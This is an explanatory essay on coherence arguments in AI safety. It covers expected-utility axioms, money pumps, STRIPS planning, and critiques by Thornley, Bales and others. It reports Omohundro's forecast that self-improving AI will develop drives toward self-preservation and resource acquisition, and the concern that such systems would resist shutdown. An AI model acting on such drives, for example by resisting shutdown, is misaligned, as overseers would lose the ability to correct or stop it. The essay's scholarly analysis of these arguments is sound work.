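# Critiques of Coherence Theorems and the Situated Critique of Rational Agents

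## The expected-utility maximizer and the planner

Writers on AI safety often argue that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as an expected-utility maximizer, because any other kind of agent can make choices that guarantee a loss. This is called a coherence argument. An expected-utility maximizer values possible results on a consistent scale, weights each value by the result's probability, and always picks the option with the highest average. Some researchers have predicted from this argument that very capable AI systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. Objections to the argument are fairly recent. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, an index on a discussion site for AI safety research, includes one by Rohin Shah from 2018 and one by Elliott Thornley from 2023.

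An older debate in AI concerned a different idealized agent, the planner, which forms a plan from its goals and a model of the world and then carries it out. The situated critique is a family of objections to that picture from philosophers of lived experience, ethnographers who watched people at work, and some robot builders. It runs from the 1960s, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began writing against AI, into the 1990s. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, dates the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's part in it to a 1984 dissertation and a 1987 book. The maximizer and the planner are worth comparing whether or not either tradition borrowed from the other.

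### Preferences and lotteries

Decision theory starts from preference. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday destination finds Cardiff more desirable, or more worth choosing, and someone who is indifferent finds them equally so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices. A view popular among economists identifies preference with the choices themselves, or the disposition to make them.

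A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers that preserve it will do. But order alone cannot determine what the agent should choose under risk. Suppose one coin toss yields an outcome numbered 2 or an outcome numbered 4, and another yields a 0 or a 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. If the 5 is renumbered as 10, the agent's ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5 compared with 3.

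The cure, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944, is to measure desires with lotteries. A lottery here is any option that yields outcomes with known probabilities. Take a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Offer this traveller either a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Say that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

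EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The traveller's lottery has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok, which the traveller likes exactly as much, also has utility 3/4. By the same calculation, a 60 percent chance of Cardiff (0.60) is worse than a sure Bangkok (0.75), and a 90 percent chance (0.90) is better.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4 and every choice stays the same. For a related reason, we can't use the numbers to compare how much two people value an outcome. Two travellers can share this whole scale even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it is only the least bad option.

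### Four conditions on preference

All of this takes for granted that an agent should rank gambles by their average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from conditions on preference alone. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X, meaning that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The four conditions, or axioms, are these, in the version that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends:

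1. Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two options, ties included.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Rankings carry along a chain.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
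4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else however small its probability.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem, because the utility function describes the agent's preferences whether or not the agent knows the function or calculates anything with it.

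Some of the axioms are harder to accept than others. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of losing their life for $10, which sounds like a rejection of continuity, but the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is harder to accept because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. One of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn, and a person chooses between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the sure money. In a second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, so the person chooses between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many people who wanted the safe option before now want the $2,500. Independence forbids this switch, because only tickets 35 to 100 have changed, and in each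 choice they pay the same under both options. No utility function over the sums of money reproduces both preferences.

So the axioms describe people badly, and many people who violate them do not seem foolish. Anyone who proposes the axioms as a standard needs to give a reason to think that an agent that violates them is worse off.

### Three trades and three cents

The usual reason is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas, and apples to cherries. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. The agent starts with an apple. A trader offers a banana for the apple and one cent, and the agent accepts. It then accepts a cherry for the banana and a cent, and an apple for the cherry and a cent. The agent now has an apple again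 but three cents less, and its preferences allow the trader to repeat the cycle.

Accepting all three trades is a dominated strategy, meaning it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The agent could have refused all three trades and kept both the apple and the three cents.

Gustafsson traces the first example of this kind to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a dean sells a new professor a circle of contracts. He traces the name "money pump" to 1965. The example assumes that each swap is worth a cent to the agent. Gustafsson defends a general version of this assumption, arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a very small amount for it.

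A harder problem is that the agent can anticipate the trick. If it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that a refusal ends the trading, it can reason backward. Once it held a cherry it would pay for the apple, so taking the cherry means finishing with an apple and three cents down. Stopping at the banana means finishing with a banana and one cent down. It prefers the banana, so it stops after one trade, with a fruit it likes better than the one it brought.

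Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the trader ask for the money first. The agent again holds an apple, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is to pay a cent and keep the apple. If the agent declines, the trader offers a cherry for the apple, and if it declines again, a banana for the apple. The agent would accept the banana. Knowing this, it would treat the second offer as a choice between a cherry and a banana, and take the cherry. The first offer is therefore a choice between the apple minus a cent and a cherry, and the agent prefers the apple. It pays a cent for an apple it already has, even though it knows what all the later offers would be. It would have done better to refuse all three offers, but its own preferences would prevent it from carrying out that plan.

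Even this version needs a premise from outside the mathematics, that one does not knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* states this as a principle of rationality. Gustafsson does not suppose that such traders are common. A set of preferences counts as irrational if any possible situation, however unlikely, would force the loss. That may be the right test for a theory of rationality, but it is a demanding one for a forecast about machines, since a machine could have circular preferences about fruit and never meet the trader.

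### The planning model

The planner has a more practical origin. In the mid-1960s the Stanford Research Institute began building Shakey, a robot meant to find its way through a set of rooms and move boxes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, described the program that would work out the robot's actions. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) describes the view behind such programs, the planning model, as one that treats action as a form of problem solving in which the actor has to find a path from an initial state to a goal state.

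In STRIPS the initial state is a list of logical statements about the world, such as that the robot is in a certain room. The goal is a statement for the program to make true. Each of the robot's actions has an operator, which consists of a name, preconditions and effects. The preconditions are statements that must be true for the action to be possible. The effects are two lists of statements, one to delete from the model and one to add. Statements on neither list carry over unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes adopted that convention to avoid what AI researchers call the frame problem. An action leaves nearly everything in the world as it was, and an earlier, purely logical system had needed explicit axioms to establish what stayed the same.

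*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) includes a story about a robot that must close a window it can reach only by standing on a box. Shakey could not close windows. One problem the paper works through in full is fetching a box from the next room, which takes two steps. In a simplified version of the window story, the robot and the box are both at the door, the robot is on the floor, and the window is open. The goal is a closed window, and three operators are available.

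| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push box to window | robot at door; box at door; robot on floor | robot at door; box at door | robot at window; box at window |
| Climb box | robot at window; box at window; robot on floor | robot on floor | robot on box |
| Close window | robot on box; box at window; window open | window open | window closed |

The program works backward from the goal, "window closed." This statement is not in the initial model, and only the operator for closing the window adds it. That operator needs the robot on the box and the box at the window, so these become subgoals. Climbing puts the robot on the box, but only if robot and box are both at the window. Pushing gets them there, and its preconditions already hold. The program can now apply the operators in forward order, updating the model after each, and check that the last model contains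 the goal. It outputs the list "push, climb, close." This example needs hardly any search because it has only three operators, but with dozens, several may look relevant at every point, and the program has to explore a tree of possible worlds.

The robot has not moved yet. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator from its routine. Applying the operator changes the model, while running the routine makes the robot act. A separate program, PLANEX, supervised the routines as they ran. It kept a table of the facts that had to hold at each step for the rest of the plan to work. In the window story, the robot fails to deliver its box because another box is already under the window. The stored plan refers to any suitable box rather than a particular one, so PLANEX can substitute the other box and continue.

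The planner's designers expected surprises, but the planner relied mostly on its own model. According to Suchman, PLANEX treated each move in the plan as completed, added a margin of error to the robot's recorded position, and requested a camera reading only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

The model also spread beyond robots. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had already written that a plan is to an organism essentially what a program is to a computer. Designers at Xerox later built a photocopier help system on the assumption, as Duguid puts it, that a user's problem amounts to a goal, and that the machine can then develop and execute the right plan for it.

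### A standard and a mechanism

The maximizer and the planner both choose among options that someone has already specified. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has preferences over a set of lotteries that contains every probability mixture of its members, whether or not anyone could ever offer them, while Shakey had only the actions its programmers had coded. Both also take their ends as given. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout the trades, and STRIPS receives its goal as a formula and has no way to evaluate it. Finally, both separate choosing from doing. In STRIPS, one program chooses the actions and another carries them out. Expected-utility theory leaves out the doing altogether. The agent picks a lottery and receives an outcome, and any skill in carrying out the choice can appear only in the probabilities.

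The four axioms of expected-utility theory set a standard for preferences but don't specify how an agent comes to meet it. The planning model is a mechanism for producing action, so it can run out of time. Nilsson and Fikes rejected the simplest search method because the tree of possible worlds would grow too large to be practical. This problem doesn't arise for an expected-utility maximizer, because the theory includes no account of how it thinks.

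An agent can therefore be either one without being the other. A machine that looks up every choice in a carefully filled-in table could satisfy all four axioms without ever forming a plan. Conversely, a planner could have the goal of having a banana, then a cherry, then an apple, and pay a cent each time. Every plan may be flawless, but the planner still ends up where the fruit trader's victim did. An agent can also be both. If a closed window has utility 1 and an open one has utility 0, then in a world without chance, a planner that reliably finds and completes the plan above also maximizes expected utility.

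Plans and utility functions can each be understood as a description of an agent's behavior or as something inside the agent that produces it. Suchman complains that writers on planning switch between these two meanings of "plan". The same confusion can arise with utility. The representation theorem supplies a utility function that describes the agent's preferences, but readers can easily conclude that the agent contains this function and consults it. The lookup table fits the same description, but the only thing it has to consult is the table.

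## What the coherence theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences already satisfy the four axioms. A forecast about AI systems needs something more, a reason to expect that those systems will satisfy them. The coherence argument supplies one in three steps:

1. The theorem premise: there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as an expected-utility maximizer.
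2. The avoidance premise: sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. The conclusion: sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected-utility maximizers.

This version follows Elliott Thornley, who set out the argument in 2023 to deny the theorem premise. According to Thornley, earlier critics had challenged the argument in many ways, but none had pointed out that the theorems it relies on do not exist.

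### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

The theorem premise seems to have entered AI safety with Steve Omohundro, who ran a company that was trying to build self-improving software. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems would converge on the design of von Neumann's economic agent and develop drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

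In a talk that September, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey the axioms that economists consider rational, but easier to argue that disobeying them will waste its resources. So Omohundro replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", which are ways for a system to use up space, time, matter or energy with no benefit from its own point of view. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste fuel driving in circles. Other vulnerabilities involve gambles, either with known odds, as in roulette, or with odds that people have to judge for themselves, as in a horse race. Omohundro concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

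In the talk, Omohundro also argued for the avoidance premise. A bird once attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car, and it came back to do so every day for a month. Evolution removes irrational behavior only in situations that animals encounter, and this bird's ancestors had not encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving system, by contrast, would consider situations in advance and repair any vulnerability it found.

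In September, Omohundro presented the argument from vulnerabilities as a reformulation of the economists' work. In an October lecture, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he instead called it the basic content of the theorem of von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann. Anyone who believed the October description would expect to find the theorem's premise in an economics textbook.

### Two cents for a switch

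The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument through a series of examples. The most ambitious, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), presents a version of Allais's puzzle in which an agent's preferences lead it to take a loss.

Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility a, and $5 million has utility b, the first preference requires a > 0.9b. The second requires 0.45b > 0.5a, or equivalently 0.9b > a, so no values of a and b satisfy both.

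Now suppose a switch has two positions, A and B, and is set to A before a coin toss. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails the player gets the certain million if the switch is at A, or the 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A therefore gives a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B a 45 percent chance of $5 million. The player prefers B and pays a cent to move the switch. The coin lands tails. The player now prefers the certain million to the gamble and pays another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have produced the same million and saved two cents. If the coin had landed heads, leaving it at A would have saved one cent.

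This works only on a player who doesn't think ahead. Someone who expects to move the switch back has no reason to move it at all, so they keep both cents even though their preferences fit no utility function. To exploit that player, a trader would need a more careful sequence of offers, like the one in which the fruit trader asks for the money first.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes the examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. For the real argument, Yudkowsky refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky admits to not knowing how to demonstrate simply. Much of the essay's case rests on the number of such results. Yudkowsky writes that expected utility is the only structure that a whole family of theorems picks out from different directions.

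### Six results

Writers on the coherence argument have cited six results in particular, and they differ a good deal.

| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does it involve dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | A utility function represents the preferences | No |
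| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results satisfy a different set of axioms | A utility function and a set of probabilities together represent the preferences | No |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy another set of axioms | Utilities and probabilities together represent the preferences | No |
| Dutch books | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | The agent is open to a certain loss exactly when its beliefs break the rules of probability, or when it updates them in the wrong way | Yes, in betting |
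| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | The beliefs have the same structure as probabilities | No |
| Complete class | Preferences over the results of actions are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes |

Thornley argues that none of these is the theorem the coherence argument needs. The von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey results are all representation theorems. They assume axioms about an agent's preferences and don't establish whether the agent loses anything by violating them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) still lists all three as coherence theorems, though it adds that they assume axioms about preferences. The theorems also differ in how they treat probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories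 of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, while Savage and Jeffrey treated them as degrees of belief. Savage derived them from the agent's preferences.

Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. Yudkowsky imagines a bookmaker who will buy or sell any number of tickets at a fixed price, where each ticket pays $1 if some event happens. If the bookmaker prices heads at 60 cents and tails at 70 cents, a customer can sell him one of each for $1.30 and will owe only $1 however the coin lands. If the prices are 60 and 30 cents, the customer can buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect $1. The bookmaker avoids a guaranteed loss only when the two prices add up to $1. But this conclusion is about beliefs, and a bookmaker with coherent odds could still have circular preferences about fruit. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs rather than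 choices.

Wald's complete class theorem shows that the policies nothing dominates are exactly the ones that some assignment of probabilities would make best. For example, suppose someone scores three policies for wet and dry days. Carrying an umbrella scores 4 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0 and 5, and wearing a newspaper as a hat scores 1 and 2. The umbrella dominates the hat because it does better in the rain and equally well on a dry day, so the hat can't have the highest expected score if there is any chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella is best when the probability of rain is above 3/7, and leaving it at home is best when the probability is below 3/7.

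But Wald's theorem assumes the scores from the start. As Thornley points out, it applies only to an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated strategies. The scores also do more than rank policies, because Wald allows an agent to pick a policy at random and values the mixture at the average of the policies' scores. This assumes some of the averaging that the coherence argument is supposed to justify.

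Thornley also finds two errors in the appendix to Omohundro's 2007 paper, where Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. First, Omohundro ignores completeness, treating preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options. Suppose someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco but has no preference between Palo Alto and either of them. These preferences contain no cycle, but no assignment of utilities can represent them, because Palo Alto's utility would have to equal both Berkeley's and San Francisco's, which must differ. Second, Omohundro leaves out continuity. For gambles with known odds, he gives what he describes as a simpler variant of an argument that Green published in 1987, but Green assumed every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except independence, including continuity, and claimed only qualified support for independence.

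### A money pump for every axiom

The coherence argument might work by combining several results instead of relying on a single theorem. If violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, then an agent immune to such losses satisfies all four. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then implies that the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Gustafsson attempts this, with a chapter of money-pump arguments for each axiom.

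A combination like this still isn't a theorem. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is true of every agent that satisfies its axioms, and accepting it requires no beliefs about rationality or machines. A money-pump argument depends on further claims about what an agent would or should do when it meets the trader, and someone can reject those claims without making a mathematical mistake.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Gustafsson first defends completeness and then uses it to defend transitivity, independence and continuity. If the money pump for completeness fails, as Thornley argues, the other three arguments lose a premise.

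Continuity is a problem in any case, because Gustafsson claims compelling money pumps for the other three axioms but only a weaker argument for this one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains why the difference matters. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for sure than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it still prefers A to B after paying a penny for A, it will pay that penny to swap a gamble with a 10 percent risk of C for a guaranteed A. It will pay the same penny to remove any smaller risk of C, even 0.01 percent.

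That isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the agent pays to remove a risk it cares about. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that an advanced AI system would necessarily avoid it. For example, a system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. Bales suggests that the argument could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption in a model of AI behavior. Both options are sensible, but under either one, the agent's fear of guaranteed losses would not account for all four axioms.

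### A rational requirement and a forecast

Gustafsson can use an imaginary trader to argue that rationality requires the axioms, but that isn't enough to forecast that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. A system can be liable to pursue a dominated strategy without ever pursuing one, so the forecast follows only if the avoidance premise also covers situations that never arise.

Bales gives the best case for that premise. People will work hard to make AI systems capable, developers and markets will drop the weaker ones, and AI will help to improve AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, these pressures should reduce them. Bales accepts that the pressures would push in that direction but doubts that they would remove exploitable preferences completely.

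Company boards are one reason for doubt. Firms face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each director's preferences can be consistent. Presumably this weakness does little harm in practice, or voting has benefits that make up for it. An exploiter would have to know the board's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. Anyone who could do all that could probably use false information or threats instead, which also work on expected-utility maximizers.

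Consistency also has drawbacks. Working out the best option over a detailed model of the world can take more computation than any system has, and the effort spent on consistency could go into other abilities. Bales describes another drawback, which counts directly against Omohundro's picture of a system that repairs itself. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it removes the cycle in its successor by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will be willing to pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would consider a change for the worse.

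*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that coherence arguments don't apply to AI systems trained to respect absolute constraints. Those arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, but developers can train systems on other kinds of reward.

Yudkowsky anticipated the problem that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that a machine will still look coherent to people if its mistakes are too subtle for them to notice. Bales reaches a similar position with a different argument, that pressure against exploitation will bring AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in common situations and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. This forecast is much more believable than the avoidance premise, but it is least informative about rare situations, and an attempt to shut a system down could easily be one of them.

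### A broader definition

Many of Thornley's readers objected to the definition. They agreed that no theorem derives expected-utility maximization from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone, but said that "coherence theorem" doesn't have to be defined so narrowly. One compared denying that coherence theorems exist to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote the 2017 essay, uses the term more broadly. It includes results that connect incoherence with dominated strategies and results that match consistent decisions or beliefs to some mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Cox's theorem are of the second kind.

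This is a fair complaint about vocabulary, but it doesn't help the argument. The avoidance premise is about dominated strategies, and calling Cox's theorem a coherence theorem does not connect it with them. Thornley answers that people can define "coherence theorem" however they like. On any definition, either the theorem premise is false or it doesn't support the conclusion.

Rohin Shah, himself a critic of coherence arguments, replied that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some conditions. Shah also offered a small theorem of the missing kind. It concerns an agent that states what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If there is no loop of worlds around which the agent would pay at every step, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted that this is a theorem but noted that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah and Thornley agreed on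 a longer statement, that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer. Even this statement is too strong unless its conditions include Wald's numerical scores, because an agent that violates only continuity has complete and transitive preferences and, as far as anyone has shown, faces no certain loss.

In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth defended the results as claims about waste, arguing that the important theorems concern agents with limited resources, such as money or energy. An agent has wasted something if it could have reached the same result using less whatever happened, and the resources it is willing to use show what it prefers. The theorems could then yield testable predictions about something as simple as a bacterium looking for food. But they require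 an assumption about what counts as a resource, and Wentworth also gave a counterexample. An idealized financial market wastes nothing in this sense, yet in general it does not behave like any single expected-utility maximizer. Wentworth concluded that the "real" coherence theorem had yet to be discovered.

### The toy theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, later proved a result that does not rely on traders or money. At each time step, the agent acts, and its action and the current state of the world together determine the next state. Only the final state has value. The theorem is that some policies (rules for choosing actions) are not optimal for any assignment of values to the final states, unless all the values are equal.

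A robot is in a building with three rooms and can get from any room to any other in one step. Its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, staying there is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as valuable as the hall and the study. The same reasoning applies when it starts in the hall or the study, so for the policy to be optimal from every room, all three must be equally valuable. A policy of always going to the study, by contrast, is optimal if the study is the most valuable room.

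The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best state reachable from it in the next step:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1)

Suppose two different states both offer a choice between A and B at the next step, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. This can be optimal only if A and B, and therefore the end states the policy reaches from them, are equally valuable. If such equalities link all the end states, directly or through a chain, the policy is optimal only if all end states have the same value. Otherwise, the equalities sort the end states into groups, and the policy's choices order these groups without cycles. Numbering the groups in that order gives a set of values for which the policy is optimal.

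This answers the complaint that nobody will ever run a money pump on an AI system, since the robot's inconsistency shows up in ordinary movement. Wentworth and Lorell add that a similar result holds for policies that are only approximately optimal. But they say the most important sense in which the theorem is a toy is that it involves no uncertainty. If the agent is unsure what state it is in, the proof fails. The theorem's values are therefore only a ranking, and a ranking does not determine which gamble an agent should take, as we saw with the earlier coin tosses.

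The theorem also bases the robot's preferences on its choices. Even if the robot has no view about how the rooms compare, its mixed choices count as evidence that the rooms are equally valuable, so the setup doesn't allow for incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell reply that any system's choices reveal some preferences, whatever other preferences the system may have. That is a reasonable way to study behavior, but it assumes completeness rather than deriving it from the avoidance of loss.

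The restriction to end states matters most. *A simple toy coherence theorem* says that if earlier steps could also carry rewards, every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. A commenter objected that the theorem already assumes an agent that is trying to maximize over outcomes. The robot that stays put may prefer not to move, in which case it gets what it wants in every room and its strategy is not dominated.

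## Preferences with gaps

Of the four axioms, the coherence argument depends most on completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three all assume it. Thornley's case against the argument depends on denying completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The axiom can seem too obvious to need a defense, because an agent that has to choose between two options ends up with one of them.

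### An egg and an album

An agent can lack a preference between X and Y in two ways. It is indifferent if it likes each at least as much as the other, so that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. It has a preferential gap if neither holds. Completeness allows indifference and rules out gaps.

A single choice won't show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a preferential gap, since it may pick either option in both cases. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two. Thornley first imagines an agent that is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. If someone adds an eleventh bill to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, and if someone removes a bill from one, the agent prefers the other. Thornley then imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, where the agent prefers neither. It prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but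 it may still have no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, or between the egg and the album with a dollar. This couldn't happen if the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, because anything better than the egg would also be better than the album.

That last step relies on transitivity. Someone could instead say that the agent is indifferent between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so its preferences are complete but intransitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions of rationality under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. The coherence argument gains little from the intransitive reading, which keeps completeness by giving up transitivity. Gustafsson adds that indifference that persists when the dollar is added is open to the same sort of money pump as a gap.

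The test also gives the distinction between indifference and gaps some practical significance. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifference as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. A gap matters only if it persists after at least some small worsening of one of the options, and Gustafsson includes this condition in the definition of a gap.

The economist Robert Aumann doubted completeness as early as 1962, calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but Aumann found this one hard to accept even as a standard. In one of his examples, which Gustafsson retells, a person chooses between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives either coffee or tea. The person prefers the cocoa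 if coffee is very likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of probabilities where the person can't say which they prefer, rather than an exact point where the preference switches.

According to Zaffalon and Miranda's *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), von Neumann and Morgenstern were also among the many authors who thought it unrealistic to assume that a decision maker can always compare the alternatives. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013), Bales, Cohen and Handfield call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and want decision theory revised to cover them.

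Completeness doesn't require an agent to store a ranking of every possible pair of options, so the common objection that no finite mind could do this doesn't count against it. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a method for finding it. On this view, a preference is a disposition to rank two things in a certain way on comparing them, so a pair that nobody has yet thought about is not a gap. Aumann's cocoa drinker has a gap because the drinker has compared the options and reached no ranking.

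### Several utility functions at once

The traveller who liked Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff gave Bangkok a single utility, 3/4. Another traveller might prefer Bangkok whenever the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, prefer the lottery whenever it is above 0.8, and have no preference in between. No single number for Bangkok captures these preferences, because every number from 0.6 to 0.8 agrees with the preferences the traveller does have.

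The standard solution is to keep all of these numbers. A set U of utility functions represents the agent, and the agent likes one option at least as much as another only when every function in the set agrees:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function in U

Two functions are enough for the egg and the album. Suppose that both value a dollar at 1.

| Option | First function | Second function |
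|---|---|---|
| Egg | 100 | 100 |
| Egg plus $1 | 101 | 101 |
| Album | 60 | 150 |
| Album plus $1 | 61 | 151 |

Both functions rank each item plus a dollar above the same item alone, so the agent prefers the extra dollar. The functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and adding a dollar to either item doesn't change that. But adding $60 to the egg raises its score to 160 on both functions, which is higher than the album's score on either.

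Decision theorists have worked out versions of this idea in detail. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau removes completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that the agent is then represented by a convex set of expected utilities, one that contains every weighted average of any two members. Incomplete preferences can therefore still be orderly. The agent resembles a committee that acts only on unanimous votes, and much of the later dispute is about whether it wastes opportunities.

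### A loss the agent can refuse

Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. Gustafsson credits a money pump for these preferences to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who published it in 1997. The agent starts with A and knows in advance what the trader will offer.

1. The trader offers the album for the egg. If the agent refuses, it keeps the egg and the trading ends.
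2. If the agent accepts, the trader offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar.

An agent that accepts both offers ends up with A−, when it could have kept A by refusing the first. This strategy is dominated, yet neither trade goes against the agent's preferences. At the first offer, the agent chooses between keeping A and moving on to a choice between B and A−. Thinking ahead doesn't rule out moving on, because the agent might end up with B, which it does not consider worse than A. At the second offer, it doesn't prefer either B or A− to the other.

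However, the agent's preferences also allow it to refuse either offer. The fruit trader's victim, by contrast, strictly preferred each thing it paid for, so its preferences led it to the loss. If Chang's agent takes the album and keeps it, its trader has only swapped an album for an egg the trader may not have wanted. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and accepts that it is an implausible scheme for exploiting anyone.

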